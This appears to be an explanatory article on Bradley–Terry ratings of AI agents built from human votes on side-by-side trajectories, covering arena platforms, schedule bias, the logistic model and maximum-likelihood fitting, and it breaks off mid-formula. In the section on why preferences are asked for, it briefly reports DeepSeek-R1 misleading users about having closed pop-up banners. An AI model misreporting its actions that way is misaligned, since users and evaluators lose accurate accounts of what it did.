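# Bradley–Terry ratings of AI agents from human comparisons of their trajectories

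## Agents, trajectories and side-by-side comparisons

A Bradley–Terry rating of an AI agent summarises how often people prefer its work to that of other agents. A platform gives two agents the same task, shows a person both attempts and asks which was better. After collecting enough votes, it fits the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that assigns each agent a single strength. It then converts these strengths to a rating scale borrowed from chess, centred on a chosen value such as 1000 or 1500. A 400-point lead means the odds are 10 to 1 that a person will prefer the higher-rated agent's attempt. Such leaderboards exist for agents that operate desktop computers, browse the web, write software and control robots.

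An agent here means an AI model together with the software that lets it act. The software passes screenshots or web pages to the model, turns the model's output into clicks, keystrokes or commands, and stops the run at some limit. The rating applies to the model and software together. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), which compares agents that build computer games, therefore lists each entrant as a pair, such as the model GPT-6 Astra inside the command-line tool Codex.

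Platforms differ in how much of the model and its surrounding software they hold fixed. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) runs every model inside the same browser-automation library, so a gap between two ratings reflects the models. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the developer's own software where it exists and a standard wrapper for the rest, so good engineering around a model can raise its rating. In *CoArena*, Kovuru and Jannu (2026) describe their own company's platform, which also admits systems in which several models plan, delegate and check one another's work. Such a system counts as one agent because the platform receives only its actions and its result.

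A trajectory is the complete record of one attempt at a task. For a desktop agent, it begins with the user's instruction and then alternates between what was on the screen and what the agent did, until the agent signals that it has finished, gives up or runs out of steps. A comparison consists of one task, two agents' trajectories on that task, and a person's verdict on them. This person, the voter, may be the task's author, a paid worker or an expert.

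### One comparison from start to finish

On Computer Agent Arena, the person who sets the task also votes. The user picks Windows or Ubuntu, then either chooses one of more than 600 prepared starting points, which have particular files or websites already open, or uploads their own files. Once the user writes an instruction, the platform draws two agents from its pool and starts two cloud machines from the same disk image. The agents work in parallel, for at most 50 steps each. The platform captures the screen before and after every action and plays the two recordings back side by side, marking where each agent clicked or typed. The user then chooses A, B, a tie or "both bad", and separately labels each attempt correct, partially correct or wrong. The platform shows the agents' names only after that.

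Wang and colleagues show a comparison in which the user asked the agents to encrypt an open PDF with a given password, then reopen it to verify the encryption. The agents, UI-TARS-1.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both reached the password settings within a dozen steps. Claude ticked the box that makes the file require a password, filled in both password fields, saved and closed the file, then reopened it and got the password prompt, which took 36 steps. UI-TARS-1.5 never ticked the box. It repeatedly clicked and typed into an unresponsive field, closed the window, returned to it, and was still typing there at step 29. The user marked Claude's attempt correct and UI-TARS-1.5's partially correct, and voted for Claude. A program that inspected only the resulting files would have found one locked and one unlocked, and would have given UI-TARS-1.5 no credit for reaching the right window.

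The machines are matched so that the vote compares only the agents. If one agent had a slower computer, or loaded a web page after its prices had changed, the vote would partly reflect that difference. Running both agents at the same time mostly prevents the second problem. In Kovuru and Jannu's more detailed specification, both agents receive the same instruction, attachments, tool definitions, step budget and time budget, and run on freshly created machines that share nothing.

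Equal conditions can still favour one kind of agent. To see how much the 50-step cap mattered, Wang and colleagues cut 100 pairs of trajectories to their first 15 steps and collected new votes from three people. The resulting ratings had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the originals. The order of the leaderboard changed even though both agents in every pair faced the same cut, so a rating depends on the platform's step limit.

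Hiding the agents' names helps keep their reputations from influencing the vote. An agent may still mention its own model in a message, so Kovuru and Jannu exclude any comparison in which the voter could see a model's name. Habits are harder to hide. Claude repeatedly stopped to take a fresh screenshot in the PDF task, for example, and a regular voter might come to recognise that.

### Why ask for a preference

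The older way to test an agent is a benchmark, a fixed list of tasks with a program that checks the outcome of each. This works well for tasks like renaming every file in a folder by a given rule, but less well for much of what people want from an agent. Anupam and colleagues point out that each new task needs its own success criterion, which takes engineering effort to write, keeps out contributors who cannot program, and restricts the test to tasks with a checkable answer. On the live web, the correct answers also change over time. Anupam and colleagues cite WebVoyager, a benchmark on 15 real websites, where only 22.3% of the tasks have reference answers that its makers expect to stay the same even in the short term.

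Other tasks have no single right answer. In one of Kovuru and Jannu's sample tasks, the agent reads two retailers' return policies and writes a paragraph on the differences that matter to a buyer. A program can check whether the paragraph draws on both pages, but the person who asked for it has to judge which of two such paragraphs is more useful. Real instructions also tend to be short and to leave things out. Those on Computer Agent Arena average about 17 words, and Wang and colleagues found that they lack a standard answer more often than benchmark tasks do. People can compare two attempts without an answer key. They can also prefer a failed attempt that got most of the way to one that got less far, whereas a pass-or-fail check would score both as zero. But a preference is relative, so the better of two useless attempts still wins its comparison.

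Preference votes became popular with chatbots, but agents are harder to judge this way. A chatbot's reply is a single piece of text that usually arrives within seconds, and the voter can see all of it. An agent's trajectory can run to dozens of steps over several minutes and change files, settings or the contents of a shopping basket along the way. If one agent takes a sensible route and another a reckless one to the same end state, checking only that state scores them equally. An agent's closing message cannot replace a record of its steps either. Anupam and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, which cannot process images, consistently misled users about having closed pop-up banners.

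So the voter needs the replay, but may not watch it closely. Anupam and colleagues had new people judge 25 of their comparisons again, from the same step-by-step animations and logs, and a verdict took 57 seconds on average. A screen replay also omits whatever an agent does through code in the background.

Some runs are too long for anyone to watch. The game-building agents that Bai and colleagues tested had median build times of 2.6 to 7.9 hours, so voters play the two finished games and pick the better one. *3DCodeBench* (2026), which covers agents that write code for 3D models, has an arena where voters can rotate two rendered objects and choose from the same four options (A, B, tie, both bad). The ratings are calculated the same way in these cases, but voters judge only the finished product, so an agent isn't penalized for hours of mistakes if it recovers from them.

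Comparisons of agents are also slow and fairly expensive. Wang and colleagues put one comparison at about 15 minutes of machine time and $1.24: 72 cents for calls to the models, 50 cents for the voter and 2 cents for the computers. They ranked 12 agents using 2,201 votes, and Anupam and colleagues ranked five models using 109.

### The trouble with win percentages

The obvious way to summarise the votes is to give each agent's share of wins. This misleads as soon as agents face different opponents. Take two agents, P and Q, that are exactly equally good. Each beats a certain weak agent 80% of the time and a certain strong agent 20% of the time. Both take part in 100 comparisons, but P mostly meets the weak agent and Q mostly meets the strong one:

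| | Wins against the weak agent | Wins against the strong agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 68 of 100 |
| Q | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 32 of 100 |

On a leaderboard of raw win percentages, P would be 36 points above an equally strong agent, entirely because of their schedules. Sports leagues have the same problem. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* notes that when teams do not play a balanced schedule, ranking by winning percentage benefits those that happen to play weaker opponents more often.

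A balanced schedule would remove the problem, but agent platforms rarely have one. Computer Agent Arena has 2,201 votes on twelve agents, which form 66 pairs, so an even split would give each pair about 33 votes. Instead, UI-TARS-1.5 has 533 votes in total and GPT-5 has 108, with a note that its votes are still limited. Agents join at different times, and the platform selects newcomers more often until they catch up. It also retires agents that do very badly over their first 100 votes, so an early entrant may have faced weak opponents that a later one never will. CoArena unbalances its schedule on purpose by favouring pairs whose outcome is hard to predict, because comparing them yields more information about the two agents. Strong agents therefore mostly meet other strong agents, and every agent's raw win percentage moves towards 50.

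A simple fix would be to calculate each agent's win rate against every opponent and average those rates with equal weight. In the example, this correctly gives P and Q 50% each. But every pair must have met often enough for each rate to be reliable, which is hard to achieve with 109 votes or even 2,201. The Bradley–Terry model needs less data because it also uses indirect evidence. If one agent usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, the fitted strengths imply that the first should usually beat the third, even if they have never met. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) presents the model as a natural extension of counting wins, from balanced tournaments to those in which competitors play different numbers of matches against opponents of varying strength.

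Bai and colleagues report raw and adjusted scores side by side. The adjusted score is the win rate the model predicts for an agent against an average opponent from the field.

| Agent's model | Raw win rate | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.2 | 69.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.8 | 69.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 30.6 | 35.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 27.4 | 25.9 |

The top two agents are 3.4 points apart in raw win rate but level after the adjustment, while the gap between the bottom two grows from 3.2 points to about 10. Differences in opponents may not explain all of this change. The adjusted score counts a tie as half a win for each side, whereas the raw rate is the share of comparisons won. The fit also gives more weight to votes on pairings that the platform rarely selected.

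### Origins

The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed in 1927 that judgments of pairs could place items on a common scale. In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out how to rate chess players from tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently developed the same model in 1952, and it is now named after them. Arpad Elo's rating system later made similar ratings familiar to chess players and introduced the 400-point scale. Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, asked the public to vote between two anonymous chatbots and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Platforms for agents then adopted the method. Anupam and colleagues built theirs from Chatbot Arena's open-source code and connected it to a pair of web browsers.

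## Win probability as a logistic function of a difference in strength

The Bradley–Terry model gives each agent one positive number, its worth. If pᵢ is the worth of agent i, the probability that a voter prefers agent i's trajectory to agent j's is i's share of their combined worth:

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

An agent of worth 3 therefore beats an agent of worth 1 in three comparisons out of four. An agent of worth 30 beats one of worth 10 equally often, because only the ratio of their worths matters.

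Leaderboards usually work with the natural logarithm of worth, which is the agent's strength: θᵢ = ln pᵢ. To rewrite the formula in terms of strength, divide the top and bottom of the fraction by pᵢ. This leaves 1 / (1 + pⱼ/pᵢ), and the ratio pⱼ/pᵢ equals e^(θⱼ − θᵢ), so

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in strength. Its graph is an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% when the strengths are equal and flattens towards 0% and 100% at the ends. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses this form by default because a strength can be any number, while a worth has to be positive.

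Adding 5 to every agent's strength would not change any of the predictions, so a platform cannot determine the scale's zero point from votes and has to set it by convention. Cattelan (2012) explains in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that two people can make identical choices in every pair even if one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all.

### Odds and log odds

The odds of winning are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. A 75% chance gives odds of 0.75/0.25, or 3 to 1. In the model, the odds that i beats j are simply pᵢ/pⱼ, and the natural logarithm of those odds is θᵢ − θⱼ. A difference in strength is therefore a log odds:

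| Difference in strength | Odds | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.69 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% |
| 1.10 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 1.79 | 6 to 1 | 85.7% |
| 3.00 | 20 to 1 | 95.3% |

Negative differences give the complementary probabilities, so an agent that is 1.10 weaker than its opponent wins 25% of the time. Equal increases in win probability can require different increases in strength. Going from 50% to 60% against a given opponent takes a gain of 0.41, while going from 89% to 99% takes a gain of 2.50, about six times as much.

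### Odds multiply along a chain

The odds that A beats B are A's worth divided by B's, and the odds that B beats C are B's worth divided by C's. Multiplying them gives A's worth divided by C's, which is the odds that A beats C. The model's main prediction is therefore that if A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A beats C at 6 to 1, or 85.7% of the time. In 1955, the statistician I. J. Good showed the converse, that assuming odds multiply in this way, with one strength per competitor, leads to the Bradley–Terry model.

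*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* includes an argument for the rule by the mathematician Thomas Jech. He considers a case where A and C never meet, but each meets B once. If A beats B and B beats C, he counts A as the winner over C. If C beats B and B beats A, he counts C as the winner. Otherwise, he counts neither. With the odds above, A is the winner with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 and C with probability 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, a ratio of 6 to 1.

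This rule lets a leaderboard use indirect evidence about two agents that have never been compared directly. With twelve agents, the model derives the win probabilities of all 66 pairs from twelve strengths, only eleven of which are free once the zero is fixed. But a chain of comparisons must connect any two agents. Cattelan points out that two studies of different sets of objects can be combined only if at least one object appears in both. An arena for browser agents and one for desktop agents therefore have no common scale if no agent competes in both.

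A survey that Cattelan uses as an example can be used to check whether odds multiply in practice. Researchers presented six universities in pairs to 303 students in Vienna and asked where they would rather spend a semester abroad. Among students who stated a preference, London beat Paris by 186 to 91 and Paris beat Milan by 121 to 59. Both odds are slightly over 2 to 1, so if odds multiply, London should beat Milan by about 4.2 to 1, or 80.7%. The actual count was 221 to 56, or 79.8%.

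The rule concerns probabilities, so individual votes can still form a cycle. With the three agents above and one vote on each pair, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/7, or 1 in 14. The opposite cycle is equally likely, so the chance of a cycle is 1 in 7 even if the model is exactly right.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Two looser conditions also rule out persistent circles, without fixing the exact odds:

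- *Weak stochastic transitivity*: if P(A beats B) ≥ 1/2 and P(B beats C) ≥ 1/2, then P(A beats C) ≥ 1/2.
- *Strong stochastic transitivity*: if P(A beats B) ≥ 1/2 and P(B beats C) ≥ 1/2, then P(A beats C) is at least as large as the larger of those two probabilities.

Both conditions must hold for every choice of three agents. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both, because when A is at least as strong as B, and B is at least as strong as C, the gap in strength between A and C is at least as big as the gap between A and B or between B and C. The model is also stricter than either condition. In the example with odds of 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, weak transitivity allows A to beat C with any probability from 50% up, strong transitivity allows anything from 75% up, and the model allows only 85.7%.

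The Vienna survey also contains three universities whose raw counts meet the weak condition and fail the strong one. Among students with a preference, 51.8% chose St. Gallen over Barcelona and 55.9% chose Barcelona over Milan, but only 50.9% chose St. Gallen over Milan. Strong transitivity requires at least 55.9%, and the Bradley–Terry rule predicts 57.7%. With fewer than 300 answers per pair, chance could easily produce a gap of this size, so these counts are weak evidence against the model. A game like rock–paper–scissors does violate both conditions, and agents that are good at different kinds of task could do the same.

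### Derivation from Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom for choices from a set of any size. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) states it as a rule about choosing in two steps. The probability of choosing an option from a set T equals the probability of first selecting a smaller set S, which contains that option, from T times the probability of then choosing the option from S. If every option has some chance of being chosen, this is equivalent to requiring that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available.

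For example, suppose a voter who watched three trajectories would pick the first with probability 50%, the second with 30% and the third with 20%. If the third is removed, the odds between the first two must stay at 5 to 3, so the voter picks the first with probability 5/8, or 62.5%.

The same calculation gives the general formula. Let pᵢ be the probability that a voter would choose agent i's trajectory from the whole field, and let S contain only agents i and j. The voter's choice from the whole field is in S with probability pᵢ + pⱼ. The axiom implies that pᵢ equals this sum times the probability of choosing i from the pair. Dividing both sides by the sum shows that the probability of choosing i from the pair is pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry formula.

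Fang and colleagues note that critics find the axiom too restrictive, and they mention a standard counterexample. A commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. If the commuter is indifferent between the buses, the axiom makes all three options equally likely, so the chance of driving falls from 1/2 to 1/3. But the commuter would probably still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses.

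An agent leaderboard could have a similar problem if it listed two almost identical versions of one model and asked voters to pick the best of three trajectories. But voters on these platforms compare only two at a time. In the bus example, every pair is an even match, which fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. The objection therefore applies to the axiom as a theory of choices among three or more options, and much less to using the formula for pairs.

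### Derivation from noisy perception

Thurstone's older approach models how the voter perceives each trajectory. The perceived quality is the agent's strength plus random noise, and the voter prefers the trajectory with the higher perceived quality. A weaker agent wins when the noise favours it by more than the difference in strength.

The Bradley–Terry model follows if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The probability that Gumbel noise falls below x is exp(−e^−x). If Y is a waiting time with an exponential distribution and a mean of 1, then −ln Y has this Gumbel distribution. Agent i's perceived quality is therefore θᵢ − ln Yᵢ, which equals ln(pᵢ/Yᵢ). Agent i's perceived quality exceeds agent j's when Yᵢ/pᵢ is smaller than Yⱼ/pⱼ.

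Yᵢ/pᵢ is also the waiting time for an event that occurs at random pᵢ times a minute on average. So the comparison is equivalent to seeing which of two bells rings first, when bell i rings at random at rate pᵢ and bell j at rate pⱼ. Bell i rings first with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). For example, a bell that rings three times as often as the other rings first 75% of the time. In terms of strengths, the difference between two independent Gumbel noises therefore follows the logistic curve.

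*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* describes a psychological explanation for noise of this shape, in which an impression comes from many small stimuli. The noise is approximately normal if the impression is their average, and Gumbel for many kinds of stimulus if it is their maximum. A voter who judges a replay by its most impressive moment would fit the second case.

Pairwise votes cannot confirm that the noise in voters' impressions follows a Gumbel distribution. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that the difference between two draws is also logistic for some other, contrived distributions, which therefore predict the same results for every pair. Only choices among three or more options single out the Gumbel distribution. A good fit to pairwise votes therefore supports the logistic curve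 but does not show how voters form their impressions.

In this account, the amount of noise also sets the unit of strength. The difference between two Gumbel noises has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so a lead of 1 in strength is smaller than the typical noise in one comparison. If voters become less careful, the fitted differences in strength shrink even though the agents have not changed. For example, if A beats B 90% of the time, their strengths differ by 2.20. If half of all votes became coin flips, A's win rate would drop to 70% and the difference to 0.85. The same difference therefore means different things on a platform with attentive voters and on one where people click through quickly.

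### Thurstone's normal noise

Thurstone used normal noise, and so does TrueSkill, Microsoft's system for matching players on Xbox. The win probability is then the cumulative normal curve of the difference in strength. Thurstone regarded the assumption of normal noise as provisional and suggested trying other distributions, including a triangular one.

The two curves are almost the same in the middle and differ at the ends. To compare them without worrying about units, take a line of agents in which each beats the next at 3 to 1, and ask how often an agent beats one further down:

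| Places apart | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 91.1% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 99.7% |

When two agents are four places apart, the weaker one wins about 1 comparison in 82 under Bradley–Terry and 1 in 290 under Thurstone. A surprising result, such as one caused by a voter clicking the wrong side, therefore shifts the fitted strengths more under Thurstone, which assumes normal noise.

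Few datasets are enough to distinguish the logistic curve from Thurstone's normal curve. For London against Milan in the Vienna survey, Thurstone's model predicts 81.3% from the other two results and Bradley–Terry predicts 80.7%. The observed figure was 79.8%, with a standard error of more than 2 points. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* also describes the fitted models as usually very similar. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017), however, reports that the choice of noise can significantly affect the statistical inference of strengths. For agents, the choice of curve matters most when a leaderboard includes very unequal competitors. Otherwise, the main advantage of the logistic curve is convenience, since odds multiply exactly and the formula needs no table of the normal distribution.

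### What is random in a comparison of agents

Thurstone considered a person judging fixed objects, so all the noise was in the judgment. A comparison of agents has at least three sources of randomness. The first is the task a user happens to submit, since an agent that is good with spreadsheets may do badly at booking travel. The second is the agent's own variation from run to run. Language models usually pick their outputs partly at random, and one different click early on can change the rest of the run. The third is the voter, since people disagree about what makes a good attempt and one person may judge the same pair differently on another day.

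The model uses a single probability for each pair of agents, which can combine different patterns of wins. If A beats B 75% of the time, A may have a 75% chance on every task, or may always win on three-quarters of the tasks and always lose on the rest. It may also be that three-quarters of voters always prefer A's style and the others never do. The expected vote totals and fitted strengths are the same in each case, but someone choosing an agent for a particular job would want to know which is true.

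Yellott showed that noise common to all the options cancels out, so it has no effect on which seems best. If a hard task lowers the perceived quality of both trajectories by the same amount, the vote is unaffected. This is a good reason to give both agents the same task. The cancellation fails when a task hurts one agent more than the other, and the odds may then no longer multiply along a chain.

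Run-to-run variation can produce the Bradley–Terry formula even if voters make no errors. Suppose A completes a task in 75% of its runs and B in 50%, independently, and the voter always prefers a completed attempt to a failed one but has no preference when both succeed or both fail. A alone succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.375, and B alone with probability 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125. Among comparisons where exactly one agent succeeds, A therefore wins three times as often as B. This matches the ratio of their odds of success, which are 3 to 1 for A and 1 to 1 for B, so these odds serve as the agents' worths in the formula. If a harder task divides both agents' odds by the same factor, the ratio stays the same.

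## Estimating strengths by maximum likelihood

The Bradley–Terry formula turns strengths into win probabilities, but building a leaderboard requires estimating the strengths from votes. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the strengths that make the observed votes most probable.

Kovuru and Jannu illustrate the method with five agents and 211 votes. They invented the votes for illustration, and they run the platform that uses the method, so the example shows how the calculation works but contains no evidence about real agents. Each cell gives the row agent's wins, losses and ties against the column agent:

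| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 8, 4 | 15, 5, 2 | 14, 4, 2 | 16, 2, 2 |
| B | | 11, 9, 3 | 12, 6, 2 | 13, 4, 3 |
| C | | | 10, 8, 4 | 12, 5, 3 |
| D | | | | 9, 7, 4 |

A tie counts here as half a win for each side, the simplest of several treatments. Agent A has 57 wins and 10 ties in 86 comparisons, so its score is 62.

### The log-likelihood

For any set of strengths, the model gives the probability of each vote. A vote for A over B has probability σ(θ_A − θ_B), where σ is the logistic function. If the votes are independent, the probability of the whole set is the product of the individual probabilities. Sums are easier to handle than products, so statisticians take the natural logarithm, which gives the log-likelihood:

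ℓ(θ) = Σ wᵢⱼ ln σ(θᵢ − θⱼ)

The sum covers every ordered pair of agents, and wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, with half a win for each tie. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, the strengths that maximise ℓ also maximise the original product.

In the example, setting all five strengths equal gives every vote a probability of 1/2 and a log-likelihood of 211 × ln(1/2) = −146.3. The best-fitting strengths raise this to −131.4. A value of 0 would mean the model had assigned every vote a probability of 1.

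A platform can also give some results more weight by multiplying their terms in the sum by a larger factor. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the leaderboard of Game Arena, where AI agents play ten games against each other and the rules decide who wins, rather than voters. The leaderboard divides each result's term by the number of results in that game, so chess and poker count equally in the overall rating even if the agents have played far more of one than the other.

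### Expected wins equal observed wins

At the maximum, the slope of ℓ with respect to each strength θᵢ is zero. Because the derivative of ln σ(x) is 1 − σ(x), each win by agent i over agent j adds 1 − Pᵢⱼ to this slope and each loss subtracts Pᵢⱼ, where Pᵢⱼ is the model's probability that i beats j. A win adds 0.1 if the model gave it a 90% chance, and 0.9 if the model gave it a 10% chance.

Adding these up over all of agent i's comparisons gives

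∂ℓ/∂θᵢ = Wᵢ − Σⱼ nᵢⱼPᵢⱼ

where Wᵢ is the agent's score and nᵢⱼ is the number of times it met agent j. The sum on the right is the number of wins the model predicts for agent i. At the maximum, each agent's predicted number of wins therefore equals its observed number.

Kovuru and Jannu's fitted strengths are 0.804 for A, 0.288 for B, −0.045 for C, −0.340 for D and −0.707 for E. For agent A, the two totals compare as follows:

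| Opponent | Comparisons | Difference in strength | Predicted win probability | Expected wins | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 24 | 0.516 | 62.6% | 15.0 | 14 |
| C | 22 | 0.849 | 70.0% | 15.4 | 16 |
| D | 20 | 1.144 | 75.8% | 15.2 | 15 |
| E | 20 | 1.511 | 81.9% | 16.4 | 17 |
| Total | 86 | | | 62.0 | 62 |

The totals agree, although A did slightly worse than predicted against B and slightly better against C and E. The same check works for the other agents, whose scores are 50, 42, 33 and 24.

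This condition corrects for an uneven schedule. In the earlier example, P and Q were equally good, but P won 68 of its 100 comparisons and Q won 32 of its 100. If P and Q both have a strength of 0, the weak opponent −1.39 and the strong one 1.39, the model predicts 80 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.2 = 68 wins for P and 20 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.2 = 32 for Q, so equal strengths fit both records exactly.

For a given schedule, the fitted strengths therefore depend only on each agent's total score. Suppose three of the 211 votes had gone the other way, so that A had one more win over B, B one more over C, and C one more over A. Every total would be the same, and so would every strength. Many such changes could create a strong cycle without changing the leaderboard. To detect a cycle, an analyst has to compare predicted and observed results pair by pair, as in the table for A.

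### The same fit as a logistic regression

Logistic regression is a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a table of inputs. To fit the Bradley–Terry model this way, make one row per vote and one column per agent. Put +1 in the column of one agent, −1 in the column of its opponent and 0 everywhere else. A comparison of A with C becomes the row

+1, 0, −1, 0, 0

with outcome 1 if the voter preferred A and 0 if the voter preferred C. The regression multiplies each entry by its column's coefficient and adds the results, which gives θ_A − θ_C. It then applies the logistic function. The coefficients are therefore the strengths, and any program that fits logistic regressions can estimate them. A tie becomes two rows with half the usual weight, one for each outcome. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* presents a package that builds the table and passes it to ordinary regression software.

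This regression normally omits the constant term that most regressions include. Hunter (2004) notes in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* that in sport the constant measures home advantage if the +1 always marks the home team. If the +1 always marked the recording on the left of the screen, the constant would measure how much voters favour the left side.

The table can also describe an agent in more detail. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil) allows several non-zero entries on each side, one for each component of a competitor. The Agent Arena project used this version to rate models, tools and software frameworks jointly. These ratings could show whether an agent does well because of its model or its framework, but only if some models appear with more than one framework.

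### One maximum and a free zero point

The log-likelihood is concave in the strengths, meaning it curves downwards or runs straight in every direction. Each vote contributes a term whose slope, 1 − σ(x), falls as the winner's lead x grows, so each term is concave, and a sum of concave functions is concave. Any point where all the slopes are zero is therefore a global maximum, so a fitting program cannot get stuck on a lower peak.

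Adding the same number to every strength changes no prediction, so the function is always flat in that direction and its maximum is a line of equally good solutions. Kovuru and Jannu chose the solution whose five strengths add up to zero. They could instead have fixed agent E at 0, which would have put A at 1.511.

The likelihood has a second flat direction if the agents can be split into two groups with no comparisons between them. Hunter proves that, once the zero is fixed, at most one set of strengths maximizes the likelihood if and only if no such split exists.

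A best fit may still not exist, because a concave function can keep rising without reaching a peak. This often happens with Bradley–Terry data.

### An agent that has never lost

Suppose a new agent wins all ten of its first comparisons, each against an opponent of strength 0. The probability of this record depends on the strength the model gives the newcomer:

| Newcomer's strength | Chance of winning one comparison | Chance of winning all ten |
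|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 28.1% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 83.4% |
| 6 | 99.75% | 97.6% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

If an agent has won all ten of its comparisons, raising its strength always makes that record more probable, so its estimate diverges to infinity. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to its strength is its observed wins minus its expected wins, which is positive at every finite strength because expected wins stay below ten. For an agent that has lost every comparison, the estimate diverges to minus infinity.

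L. R. Ford showed in 1957 that a finite, unique solution exists exactly when, for every division of the agents into two groups, some agent in each group has beaten some agent in the other. Equivalently, there must be a chain of wins from every agent to every other. The condition fails if an agent is undefeated, because no one in the group of all the other agents has beaten it.

Maximum likelihood can also fail to give finite estimates when every agent has both won and lost. Suppose A and B have each beaten the other, and so have C and D, but A and B have won all their comparisons with C and D. The votes then put no upper limit on the gap between the two pairs. Hunter explains that whenever one group has won all its comparisons with the other agents, doubling the worth of every agent in that group increases the likelihood. A single tie between the groups prevents this if ties count as half-wins,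 because each group then has part of a win over the other.

The problem is common in real data. Hunter fitted a version of the model for races with many competitors to the 2002 NASCAR stock-car season, and had to remove four of the 87 drivers because they had finished last in every race they entered. A leaderboard can hardly remove an undefeated new agent, since that may be the one readers most want to know about. Kovuru and Jannu note that Ford's condition routinely fails in the early days of an arena.

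### Penalties, priors and shrinkage

The usual repair is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the strengths. Kovuru and Jannu maximise

ℓ(θ) − (r/2) Σ θᵢ²

with r = 0.001. As an undefeated agent's strength increases, the gain in likelihood becomes smaller and smaller while the penalty grows ever faster, so the total peaks at a finite value. The penalty also removes the flat direction, because it is smallest when the strengths average zero.

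The penalty is a prior, an assumption about the strengths before any votes arrive. It corresponds to a normal distribution centred on 0 with variance 1/r. With r = 0.001, the standard deviation is about 32, so the prior barely constrains the strengths. Plomecka and colleagues use r = 1, which gives a standard deviation of 1, in the program that decides which agents should play next.

Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, prefers a prior with a more concrete meaning. He assumes that a competitor's chance of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. This is equivalent to giving every competitor two fictitious games against an average opponent, one won and one lost. No agent is then undefeated, and Ford's condition always holds.

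The three choices give very different results for the newcomer with ten wins out of ten:

| Repair | Fitted strength | Implied chance of beating an average opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty with r = 0.001 | 7.23 | 99.9% |
| Two fictitious games | 2.40 | 91.7% |
| Penalty with r = 1 | 1.63 | 83.7% |

In the middle row, the fictitious games give the agent 11 wins and 1 loss, so its odds are 11 to 1 and its strength is ln 11 = 2.40. The votes are the same in each row, so the strengths differ only because of the penalty. For this reason, Kovuru and Jannu do not publish a fitted rating until an agent has 30 comparisons. The rule helps because most agents will have lost at least once by then, but an agent that won all 30 would have the same problem. With r = 0.001, its fitted strength would be 8.2 and would still depend mainly on r.

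The drawback of a penalty is that it shrinks every strength towards zero. At the new maximum, an agent's observed wins exceed its expected wins by rθᵢ. With r = 0.001, the difference for agent A in the five-agent example is 0.0008 of a win, which is negligible. With r = 1, it would be about 0.8 of a win, and A's strength would fall from 0.80 to about 0.76. The change is small because A has 86 comparisons. A given penalty moves an agent's strength more when the agent has fewer comparisons, so a strong newcomer is rated closer to average than an equally strong agent with a long record.

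### Three ways to find the maximum

No general formula gives the strengths directly, so programs start from a guess and improve it in rounds. Zermelo's method of 1929 is still in use. It works with worths, pᵢ = e^θᵢ, and rearranges the condition that expected wins equal observed wins:

pᵢ = Wᵢ / Σⱼ [nᵢⱼ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)]

The worths appear on both sides, so the method repeats the calculation until they agree:

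1. Give every agent a worth of 1.
2. Put the current worths into the right-hand side to get a new worth for each agent.
3. Rescale the worths so that their product is 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the worths stop changing.

In the first round, agent A's worth before rescaling is 62 / (86/2) = 1.44, which is just twice its share of wins. Later rounds account for its opponents' strengths.

Hunter explains why every round increases the likelihood. The difficult part of the log-likelihood is the term −ln(pᵢ + pⱼ), which combines the worths of two agents. He replaces this curve with its tangent line at the current worths, which lies below the curve everywhere else. The simplified function splits into a separate piece for each agent, and step 2 gives its exact maximum. Since the simplified function equals the log-likelihood at the current worths and never exceeds it, any step that raises the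 simplified function raises the log-likelihood by at least as much. Methods of this kind are called MM algorithms, for minorization–maximization. Plomecka and colleagues use one to calculate the published ratings of 39 models.

Zermelo's method can be slow. Newman arranges the same condition differently:

pᵢ = Σⱼ [wᵢⱼpⱼ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)] / Σⱼ [wⱼᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)]

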